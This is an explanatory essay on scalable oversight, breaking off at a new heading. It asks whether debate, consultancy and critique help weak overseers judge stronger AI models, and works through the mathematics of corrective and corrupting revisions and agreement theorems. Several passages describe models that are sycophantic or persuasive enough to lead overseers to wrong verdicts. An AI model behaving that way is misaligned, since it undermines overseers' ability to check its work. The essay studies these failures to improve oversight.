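# Whether repeated exchanges between weak overseers and strong AI models converge on truth

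## The problem: judging a model that knows more than you

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The *overseer*, which many experiments call the judge, is a person or a smaller AI model that decides whether to accept the larger model's answer. It must do this even though, by assumption, it knows less than the larger model or reasons less well.

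The overseer can question the model and object to its replies before reaching a verdict. Sometimes this improves the verdict, but a long conversation can also end with the overseer adopting the model's opinion, right or wrong. The two outcomes may feel much the same to the overseer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks to a model. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unless someone points it out, and the supposed flaw may itself rest on a mistake the person cannot see. Replacing the human judge with a second strong model does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to trust that model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and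 colleagues, 2025) calls this a dependency trap: people want AI most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need expert judgment there to know that the AI is still reliable. Developers also commonly train models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and if the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are.

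This problem is already routine in software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that AI coding systems quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The team's stated aim is the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or reverted changes, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that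 one proposed change there went through more than fifty rounds of review in a night. The number of rounds does not by itself show whether the later ones improved the code.

### One program, four arrangements

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows the overseer's difficulty with a small example. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder called "/safedir". Its solution works out the file's full path and checks whether that path starts with "/safedir". This looks right, but the path of a file in a folder called "/safedir-private" also starts with those characters, so the function will open it.

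That function could also be part of a program of several thousand lines that a reviewer asked a model to write because they could not have written it themselves. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which the experimenters know and the overseer does not. Here, it is that the program is faulty. Whether the reviewer discovers this depends a good deal on what help they get.

With no help, the reviewer reads what they can and tries the program out. A file inside the permitted folder opens. A file in some quite different folder does not. The reviewer approves. Plenty of programmers now work this way by choice: *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes "vibe coding", in which they rely on how the software behaves and mostly do not examine the code. The method catches the faults that the reviewer thinks to try. (In question-answering experiments the unaided verdict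 is barer still, since the overseer often sees only the question and the possible answers.)

In *consultancy*, the reviewer can question a model that argues for one answer. Suppose the reviewer asks how the program keeps people out of other folders. The model replies that the program compares the start of the full path with the name of the permitted folder, which is true and sounds fine. A question about folders with similar names would expose the bug, but a reviewer who knew to ask it would have nearly found the bug already.

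Consultancy comes in two forms, and it matters a lot which one an experiment used. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the first, in which the consultant is randomly assigned one of two answers to defend and so argues for a false one half the time. They intended this as a worst case of what training on human approval might produce, but ordinary assistants are not assigned answers at random. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose which answer to argue for, while training it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the free choice but dropped the training, and *open consultancy* now often means only that the model argues for its own answer.

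An overseer who always agrees with an assigned consultant is right half the time, but one who always agrees with an open consultant is right as often as the model is. In one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues, the model was correct on 75% of questions, so an overseer could score 75% under open consultancy without checking anything. A high score under open consultancy therefore means little until it is compared with the score from always agreeing.

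In a *single critique*, another model, the *critic*, assesses the answer for the overseer, with no further exchange. On the file function, OpenAI's CriticGPT warned that users could get round the check "by naming directories similarly", and it suggested a safer comparison. The reviewer can test this warning by making a folder with a similar name and seeing whether the program opens a file in it, which takes far less skill than writing the program. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had earlier tried critiques on summaries, where they helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But critics also invent bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can lead a person into a mistake they would not have made alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes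 between treating what the critic says as a claim to verify, as the reviewer does by making the folder, and treating it as testimony to summarise.

Critique is also the arrangement most likely to be in everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues say that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change within OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, though the statement may be true of debate.

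*Debate*, proposed by Irving and colleagues, sets two models against each other before an overseer who decides. One argues that the program is safe because it works out the full path before checking it. The other argues that "/safedir-private" gets through. The first replies that the server has no such folder, and the second responds that anyone with permission to create folders could add one. These replies to the other side's earlier speeches are called *rebuttals*, and a single critique leaves them out. Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they regard as an empirical matter. In most versions, the experimenters assign the two sides. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer, which seems closer to what one would want from a code reviewer.

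### What another round can add

A *round* is one turn by each party, after which either may revise its position. An example from Irving and colleagues illustrates the case for having more than one. Asked where the judge should go on holiday, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first model points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali is again the better choice. A judge who stopped before that last statement would have had a sensible reason to choose Alaska but would have been wrong.

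The overseer's own questions can also break an argument into parts that are easier to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a user who starts from a high-level argument and then challenges one premise or asks for a test that can be run. The authors count a passed check as evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing a false claim. A question that only asks for clarification may suggest a later check, but its answer is not evidence, even if it feels helpful.

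How much a round can add also depends on what the overseer could see at the start. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while debaters could reveal short verified quotations from it, on average up to 1.8% of the text per round. More rounds therefore gave the judge more evidence almost automatically, and enough rounds would have revealed the whole story. The code reviewer, by contrast, can see every line of the program from the start. Another round helps the reviewer only if it points to the right line or suggests a test worth running, and even a long exchange may do neither.

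Meanwhile the model has had another turn to persuade, and it chooses what to mention. This makes the holiday example less reassuring, because a judge who is swayed by every statement ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last. People also have their own biases. Recchia and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it is not, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who thinks the model is generally competent, as anyone using it presumably does, is already inclined to approve its answer.

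The reviewer can also influence the model. Models are prone to *sycophancy*, saying what supports the view the other person has expressed, so if a reviewer remarks early on that the program looks fine, the model may say so too. The two then agree without having tested the program. Extra rounds also add risk when the program is correct because, as Zhang and colleagues note, each further check gives a true claim another chance to fail if the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake.

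### Stand-ins for people and for hard questions

Researchers mostly care about the case where a person oversees a model well beyond human ability, on a question nobody can settle independently. No one can run that experiment and score it, so researchers usually replace at least one part of the setup, and often two.

In experiments, a weaker AI model often takes the person's place because it is cheaper and faster. Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million calls to language models. Michael and colleagues, who used human judges and mostly human debaters, took from February to August 2023 and needed 19 people to study a single reading task. But a weak model has different weaknesses from a person. It does not get bored, for example. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Kenton says that inconsequential features, such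 as which debater had the last word, can sway a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say their simulations, which use models on both sides, do not estimate how reliably people carry out checks. A larger gap, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that nobody knows whether people will be able to follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments, and testing a small model as the judge of a larger one does not settle this.

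The other substitution is to use questions with known answers, so that researchers can score the verdicts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end. In their experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer key of an existing test. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to say how good a result is, because they can't compare it with what an expert could have got from the same model.

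Testing oversight on questions with known answers creates further problems. To make the overseer weaker, experimenters often hide a text from it. That overseer lacks information, whereas the code reviewer lacks skill, so help that works for one may do little for the other. For programs, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, so the correct verdict was known. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than naturally occurring ones, but they were not representative of the mistakes models make. A person had already spotted all the natural bugs, so that sample left out the ones people miss. Elasky and colleagues use competitive programming problems, where a set of tests settles whether a solution works, but a real reviewer who had such tests would hardly need a debate. Many questions also have no answer key. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics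 and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objects in the Quanta Magazine article that the debate experiments used answers that were clearly right or wrong, while much of what people ask is less clear-cut.

For decades, researchers have asked panels and discussion groups factual questions, let the members exchange answers or arguments, and recorded who changed their minds and whether the change was an improvement. This is close to what we want to know about overseers, and Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that work on debate needs to learn how people actually judge arguments. But panel members are a poor match for a strong AI model. They are roughly peers, any of whom may turn out to be the one who knows the answer, and none has been trained by a process that rewarded whatever answers people approved of. We can therefore learn a fair amount from these studies about how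 listeners revise their views, but much less about what happens when the speaker has had practice at persuading them.

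## Convergence, agreement and accuracy are different things

Suppose that after each round the overseer and the model both give a probability that a program is faulty. *Convergence* means that these positions move less and less from round to round, wherever they end up. *Agreement* means that the two positions are within a stated distance of each other, say five percentage points. The two parties can agree after the second round and disagree after the third. *Accuracy* is how closely the overseer's position matches the ground truth or, if the overseer gives yes-or-no verdicts, how often those verdicts are correct over many cases. A record of the positions is enough to check for convergence and agreement, but checking accuracy also requires the ground truth.

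Here are four invented exchanges about the function that was supposed to open files only in "/safedir". Each pair gives the overseer's probability that the function is faulty, then the model's. The function is faulty, so the ideal probability is 100%.

| What happens | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They settle on the same wrong answer | 40, 10 | 20, 10 | 13, 10 | 11, 10 |
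| They settle 30 points apart, both wrong | 45, 5 | 37, 5 | 35, 5 | 35, 5 |
| They agree on a wrong answer but keep moving | 30, 32 | 12, 15 | 41, 38 | 9, 11 |
| They stay apart while both become more accurate | 30, 60 | 40, 70 | 50, 80 | 60, 90 |

The first exchange has convergence and agreement, but it leaves the overseer much further from the truth than before. The second has only convergence, because both parties have run out of things to say. The third has only agreement, as might happen if a sycophantic model followed an overseer who kept wavering. In the fourth, the gap between the parties never narrows, but the overseer goes from thinking the program is probably safe to thinking it is probably faulty. Someone who judged these exchanges by how closely the parties ended up agreeing would prefer the first to the fourth.

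Groups of language models can agree on a wrong answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of three models that discussed multiple-choice questions. When the experimenters made the relations between the models more positive, the share of initially disputed questions that ended in a unanimous wrong answer rose from 11.2% to 32.0%. Discussion can also reduce agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), groups of models lacked a majority answer on 2 of 500 questions before a debate and on 76 after one round.

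### The arithmetic of revision

When there are only two possible verdicts, every revision either helps or hurts. A *corrective change* goes from a wrong verdict to a right one, and a *corrupting change* goes from a right verdict to a wrong one. Let *a* be the overseer's accuracy before a round, *c* the chance that the round corrects a wrong verdict, and *k* the chance that it corrupts a right one. Of the right verdicts, a share 1 − *k* stay right. Of the wrong ones, a share *c* become right. So

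next-round accuracy = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, *c*(1 − *a*) − *ka*. The round therefore helps only if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *ka*.

This condition is harder to meet when the overseer is more often right at the start, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right verdicts to spoil. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that *c* must be more than three times *k* at 75% initial accuracy and more than nineteen times *k* at 95%. An overseer who starts at 95% and changes more than about one in nineteen of its right verdicts to wrong ones will therefore be less accurate after the exchange, even if it fixes every error.

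Reitich also gave two small language models the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each redo them after seeing the other's worked solutions. Mistral rose from 34.6% correct to 85.2%, changing 263 wrong answers to right ones and 10 right answers to wrong ones. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, correcting 32 answers and getting 114 wrong that it had previously got right. Llama had made only 81 errors at first, so even correcting all of them would not have made up for the 114 new ones. An overseer is supposed to be in Mistral's position, hearing from a party that knows more. But on questions the overseer already handles well, it has more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

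For a single round, all this is bookkeeping and holds for any set of before-and-after verdicts. If *c* and *k* also stay the same from round to round, the formula shows where a long exchange ends up. Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, that is, when *c*(1 − *a*) = *ka*. Solving for *a* gives the resting point:

*a* = *c*/(*c* + *k*).

If each round has a fixed chance *c* of correcting a wrong answer and a fixed chance *k* of spoiling a right one, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *k*) wherever the overseer starts. With *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, that is 75%. Over three rounds, an overseer who starts at 60% rises to 66%, 69.6% and 71.8%, while one who starts at 90% falls to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%. Each round multiplies the distance from 75% by 1 − *c* − *k*, here 0.6. The same kind of conversation makes the first overseer more accurate and the second less accurate, even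 though it is three times as likely to fix a given error as to spoil a given right answer.

Individual verdicts keep changing after average accuracy converges. In this example, each further round corrects 7.5% of all verdicts and makes another 7.5% wrong, so 15% of verdicts change while average accuracy stays the same.

### Constant rates and no memory

The resting point depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rates stay constant. The second is that the exchange has no memory, so what happens next depends only on whether the current verdict is right.

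There is some evidence that a process like this exists. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for a language model that answers a question repeatedly. They built on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separated keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at six levels from 0% to 100%, its accuracy ended at the same value each time. Its rates of correction and corruption stayed nearly constant over the rounds. But the experiment removed most of the model's memory by design, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. A person talking to a model remembers the earlier arguments, and will probably find the fifth version of an argument less persuasive than the first.

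Reitich tested the memory assumption in a chain of two revisions. On average, the correctness of the intermediate answer alone predicted the outcome of the whole chain fairly well, with transition rates off by 2 to 6 percentage points, but the error reached 13 points for some types of problem. Rates can also drift simply because questions differ. Errors that are easy to correct tend to be corrected first, leaving the harder ones.

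If both rates fall together, the exchange can stop before it reaches the resting point. Suppose *c* and *k* start at 0.3 and 0.1 and halve after every round. The overseer who began at 60% now stops at about 69%, and the one who began at 90% stops at about 81%. Both have converged only because they have nearly stopped revising, and their final accuracy still depends on their starting accuracy.

Accuracy ends up lower if the rate of correction falls while the rate of corruption does not. With *c* halving each round and *k* fixed at 0.1, the overseer who starts at 60% reaches 66% after one round, then drops to 64.5%, 60.7% and 56.1%, so it would have been best to stop after the first round. Constant rates cannot produce a rise followed by a fall as long as *c* + *k* is below one, so a curve of this shape suggests that the rates changed between rounds.

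Such changes do occur when language models revise their own work. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), one model made almost all its corrections in the first round, while two others kept improving through the third. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less able to recognise right answers that remained under review, which would raise *k*. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) shows the clearest rise and fall in accuracy. Models received questions in parts and made successive attempts at an answer, and their accuracy climbed from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% by the tenth. These figures don't cleanly measure *c* and *k*, because some of the rise may reflect the information that arrived along the way, and conversations that reached a tenth attempt may have involved harder questions.

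*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the small model GPT-4.1-nano became more accurate over repeated turns on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The starting point can also explain this seemingly odd result, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong has few correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

### How many corrupting changes to expect

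Suppose an experiment finds that most changes of verdict were corrupting. It is tempting to conclude that the exchange misled the overseers, but overseers who revised at random could produce the same result. Let every verdict, right or wrong, flip with the same chance *f*. Corrupting changes then make up *af* of all cases and corrective changes (1 − *a*)*f*, so the corrupting share of changes is

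*af* / [*af* + (1 − *a*)*f*] = *a*.

If an overseer's revisions are unrelated to the truth, the share that are corrupting equals its initial accuracy. An overseer that starts at 80% accuracy and revises at random will make about four corrupting changes for every corrective one, because it had four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

A corrupting share above one half means that accuracy fell. A share above the initial accuracy means that the revisions were worse than random, which is much better evidence that the overseer was misled. When the share is above one half but below the initial accuracy, the overseer was better than chance at picking out its errors but still gave up more right answers than it gained.

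For example, a model can become less accurate by reviewing its own answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to reconsider its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. It changed 159 right answers to wrong ones and 122 wrong answers to right ones, so 57% of its changes introduced errors. About 89% of its original answers were right, so if it had picked answers to change at random, about 89% of the changes would have introduced errors. The model therefore had some ability to tell which answers needed changing, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points.

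*Jagged Judges* (2026) studies AI judges under pressure to change their verdicts. In an invented example from the paper, a judge has three of five verdicts right, and a persuader flips all five. Because every verdict flips, the corrupting share, which is the share of flips that go from right to wrong, has to equal the judge's initial accuracy of 60%. For real AI judges, the measured shares ranged from 56% to 70%, and how strongly they suggest misleading pressure depends on how accurate the judges were at the start.

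People's revisions can look better when compared with random revision than their final accuracy suggests. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people for ten yes-or-no forecasts, then showed each person a two-to-one majority against their own answer. Few people changed their minds, and changes for the better roughly balanced changes for the worse. On eight of the ten questions, most participants had started with the right answer, so random revision would have produced more changes for the worse than for the better.

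However, a low corrupting share can also come from a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose overseers are right on 95% of the easy questions and never revise those answers. On an equal number of hard questions, they are right 55% of the time and revise at random. Overall accuracy is 75%, but only 55% of the changes are corrupting. The overseers seem to be finding their errors, but they have only revised answers to the hard questions at random. Researchers should therefore compare questions of similar difficulty where they can. When questions have more than two possible answers, some changes go from one wrong answer to another. The benchmark then applies to corrupting changes as a share of all changes, including those between wrong answers.

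### Why confidence and consensus are poor substitutes

Outside an experiment, nobody has the ground truth to check an overseer's judgments against. The overseer's confidence is a usable substitute if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases to which the overseer gives a probability of 80% turn out true. But an exchange can raise confidence without adding evidence, for instance by repeating a view the overseer already holds. Bolger and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Boje and Murnighan in which larger panels were more confident than smaller ones and slightly less accurate. The experiment had at most seven groups per condition, so it shows that higher confidence can accompany lower accuracy, but not how often it does.

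Agreement is informative when the parties reach it separately. Suppose an overseer answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they give the same answer before talking, that answer is right about 86% of the time. The model is wrong about 27% of the time when they differ and 14% when they agree, so disagreement is a useful warning. If the overseer always adopts the model's answer, the overseer's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but disagreement can no longer warn of the model's errors because the two always agree.

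Something similar happens in debates among language models. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate was little more accurate than a majority vote taken beforehand, but consistently increased the number of unanimous wrong answers. The models also became more alike in which questions they got right, so three matching answers were weaker evidence than they seemed. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one member of a group had the right answer on 53.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems, but the group's final answer was right on only 20.7%. Ending a debate as soon as everyone agrees does not solve this. On engineering questions in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), debates under this rule ended after an average of 1.8 rounds, and 17.4% of the answers were wrong.

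*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a more general argument against discarding disagreement. It proves that a judge who sees only the points on which two debaters agree can do no better than one who sees everything, and does worse whenever the discarded disagreements contained information about the answer. The proof assumes that the judge makes the best possible use of what it sees. In practice, a weak overseer might do better with a shorter, less confusing record, but testing this would require comparing its answers with the correct ones, because agreement alone doesn't show accuracy.

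To tell improvement from agreement, an experimenter needs the overseer's private verdict before the exchange, its verdict after each round, and the ground truth. The first verdict gives the initial accuracy, and it should be private so that a sycophantic model can't adapt to it. The later verdicts show when accuracy peaked and whether the overseer switched to a wrong answer and then back to the right one. Measuring agreement also requires the model's answer after each round.

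The experimenter has to record these verdicts for each case, because totals don't show which answers changed. Reitich gives the example of a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. Those totals would be the same whether it corrected none of its nine errors and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made seventeen right answers wrong.

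Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that those ending in a wrong answer averaged 5.6 human turns, compared with 4.5 for those ending in a right one. The extra turns may have misled people, or people may have kept asking because they found the question hard. Without people's first verdicts, we can't tell which from the number of turns and the final answer.

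## Agreement theorems: when talking must improve the answer

Agreement theorems concern people who start from the same assumptions, see different evidence and tell each other their conclusions. Under certain conditions, such people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Some later theorems also guarantee that their opinions become more accurate on average, so an overseer and a model that met the conditions would have good reason to keep talking.

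### Aumann's theorem

A *prior* is the set of probabilities someone starts with, and a *posterior* is the probability they give to an event after seeing evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal.

Suppose an overseer and a model are discussing whether a program is faulty. A common prior means that they would give the same probability if they had seen the same evidence. *Common knowledge* of their posteriors means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Honesty matters here because Aumann notes that two people reach common knowledge if they "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other".

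Two parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which could be four versions of a program, of which versions 1 and 4 are faulty. The model can tell only whether the version is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The overseer can tell only whether it is version 4. If the version is 1, the model puts the chance of a fault at 50%, because one of versions 1 and 2 is faulty, and the overseer puts it at 33%, because one of versions 1, 2 and 3 is faulty. Each can work out the other's estimate. But the overseer can't rule out version 3, and in that case the model wouldn't know whether the overseer's estimate was 33% or 100%. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

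The overseer and the model reach the same estimate by talking. The overseer says 33%, from which the model can infer that the version is not 4. The model then answers 50%. If the version were 3, the model would have worked that out by now and answered 0%, so the overseer can rule out version 3 and move to 50% as well. If the model had answered 50% before the overseer spoke, the overseer would have learned nothing, because the model would have given that answer whatever the version.

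The theorem's proof starts with the set of all cases that the two parties' common knowledge leaves open. If the model's probability of a fault is common knowledge, it must be the same throughout this set, say 50%. The set divides into groups of cases that the model can't tell apart. Weighted by the prior, half the cases in each group are faulty, so half of the whole set is faulty. The same reasoning, applied to the groups of cases that the overseer can't tell apart, shows that the overseer's probability also equals the faulty share of the whole set, so the two probabilities are equal.

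Another of Aumann's examples shows that the same probability can rest on different amounts of evidence. Two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and when they hear each other's number, both move to 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so if neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, they may not agree on 1/2 straight away. Further announcements will lead them to agree, but only because they also share a prior about the number of tosses.

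According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), Aumann's proof relies on assumptions that his theorem doesn't state. It must be common knowledge what the shared prior is and that each person updates on it by the rules of probability. An overseer and a language model are unlikely to know this about each other. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic biases.

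### How many messages it takes

In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied what happens when two such people take turns announcing their posteriors, each updating on what the other has just said. If the world has finitely many possible states, they reach the same posterior after finitely many announcements, though this could take far more announcements than anyone has time for.

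*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proved that the number of messages two people need to reach approximate agreement need not depend on how much they know. For their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, 1,000 messages are enough for a 90% chance of ending up within ten percentage points. The number still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²) if each message says only whether the sender's estimate is above, close to or below that of an outsider who has heard the conversation but seen none of the evidence.

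However, stating opinions in turn can be an inefficient way to agree. Aaronson constructed a case in which it takes nearly 1/ε² messages, although a different protocol needs only two short messages.

These conversations are also quite unlike human ones. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. If both are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a compromise. Perfect reasoning takes a great deal of computation. Aaronson's method of imitating it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε = δ = 0.1.

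*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a protocol under which people and AI systems come to agree even if they start with different priors, but the upper bound on the number of messages grows with the number of possible states of the task. For two parties and one task, the bound is on the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where *D* is the number of states. A task that depends on thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so the bound is of little practical use there.

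Nayebi also proves that for *N* parties and *M* tasks, some problems require at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits of communication, whatever the protocol. This is impractical for enormous numbers of tasks or parties. For one overseer, one model and one question, the lower bound is only on the order of log(1/ε), which Aaronson had already shown. The parties in Nayebi's proof have a common prior, so the bound does not show that agreement takes much more communication when priors differ. The extra communication appears only in the upper bound, and a better protocol might avoid it.

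None of these results on conversation length shows whether the agreed answer is right. Aaronson deliberately set that question aside, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still listed the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the perfect reasoners with parties who only have to be calibrated in a particular way. Its example is a doctor working with a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

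The protocol runs over a long series of cases. In each case, the model receives its evidence and outputs a prediction between 0 and 1. The person, who may have different evidence, replies with their own prediction. They take turns revising until two successive predictions are within ε of each other. Then both receive the true outcome, and the next case begins.

The condition on the parties is called *conversation calibration*. Take all the cases in which the conversation reached a certain round, the previous speaker said *p* and the current speaker said *q*. Among those cases, the average outcome must be *q*. If the model has just said 30% and the overseer replies 60%, then 60% of the programs for which this happened at this point in the conversation must be faulty. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for both speakers. (The formal definition groups the previous speaker's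 predictions into narrow ranges and allows for small errors.)

Conversation calibration is a much weaker condition than Aumann and Aaronson assumed. A perfect reasoner's predictions would be right on average given the entire conversation and all the evidence the reasoner had seen, whereas conversation calibration takes only two numbers into account. The parties don't need a common prior, or any prior at all. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior meets the condition however the other party behaves, so results like Aaronson's follow as a special case.

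If both parties are conversation-calibrated and there are enough cases, then in at least a share 1 − δ of them the two come within ε of each other after at most

2/(ε²δ) rounds,

where a round here is a single prediction by one party. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 2,000 rounds. The factor of 2 leaves room for calibration errors, and the limit approaches 1,000 as these errors vanish.

Collina, Goel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that turns any predictive model into one that meets the condition. It keeps the model's opening prediction and adjusts later ones using the outcomes of earlier cases. The number of cases it needs is proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is again a billion for ε = δ = 0.1, before any constant factor. This is a worst-case guarantee and real data may require fewer, but a billion cases is far more than a human overseer could work through.

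### Why calibrated revisions reduce error

Let *p* be the previous speaker's prediction, *q* the new one, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the program is faulty and 0 if it is not. The squared error of the old prediction is (*p* − *y*)². Writing *p* − *y* as (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *y*) and multiplying out gives

(*p* − *y*)² = (*p* − *q*)² + (*q* − *y*)² + 2(*p* − *q*)(*q* − *y*).

Now average over all the cases with the same *p* and *q*. Calibration means that *y* averages *q* in these cases, so *q* − *y* averages zero and the last term disappears. Averaging over all pairs of *p* and *q* then gives

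old squared error − new squared error = average of (*p* − *q*)².

Each revision therefore lowers the average squared error by exactly the average squared distance between the two predictions. Suppose the model gives each of 100 programs a 30% chance of being faulty, the overseer gives each a 60% chance, and 60 are faulty. The model's average squared error is 0.33 and the overseer's is 0.24, a difference of 0.09, or 0.3².

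Disagreement therefore cannot last. As long as the parties are more than ε apart in more than a share δ of all cases, each round lowers the average squared error by more than δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. If the model's opening predictions are themselves calibrated, their average squared error is at most 0.25, which cuts the 1,000 rounds in the example to 250. (Aaronson's proof follows an equivalent quantity, the average square of the estimates.)

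The improvement holds only on average. Of the 100 programs above, 40 had no fault, and for those the move from 30% to 60% was away from the truth.

The theorem also doesn't compare the result with the verdict the overseer would have reached alone, because the overseer's first prediction in the protocol comes after the model has spoken. Suppose an overseer would be right 90% of the time without help, and a calibrated model is right 60% of the time. If the overseer just repeats the model's numbers, the overseer is calibrated too and the two agree at once, but the overseer's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. A perfect reasoner would not ignore its own evidence like this, but conversation calibration allows it. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell in a similar way after it saw Mistral's solutions in Reitich's experiment.

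### Exchanging recommendations instead of probabilities

Collina, Goel and colleagues also consider parties who only recommend actions, such as approving a program, rejecting it or running more tests. Each recommends whatever has the highest expected value on its own predictions, using a scale of value from 0 to 1 that both parties know. They stop when each thinks that the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than its own. With the corresponding form of calibration, this takes at most

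1/(εδ) + 1 rounds

in all but a share δ of cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 101 rounds, compared with 2,000 for probabilities.

The limit is lower because the parties make faster progress. When a calibrated overseer replaces the model's recommendation with one the overseer considers more than ε better, the new one is that much better on average. If they disagree in this way in a share δ of cases, each round therefore improves the average recommendation by at least δε, which is 0.01 here, whereas the guaranteed improvement in squared error was only δε², or 0.001.

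The two limits don't measure quite the same thing, though. An overseer who thinks a fault is 60% likely and a model that puts it at 95% may both recommend more tests, which counts as agreement under this protocol. That may be enough for a code reviewer, but not for someone who wants to know how likely the fault is.

### Agreeing without knowing the answer

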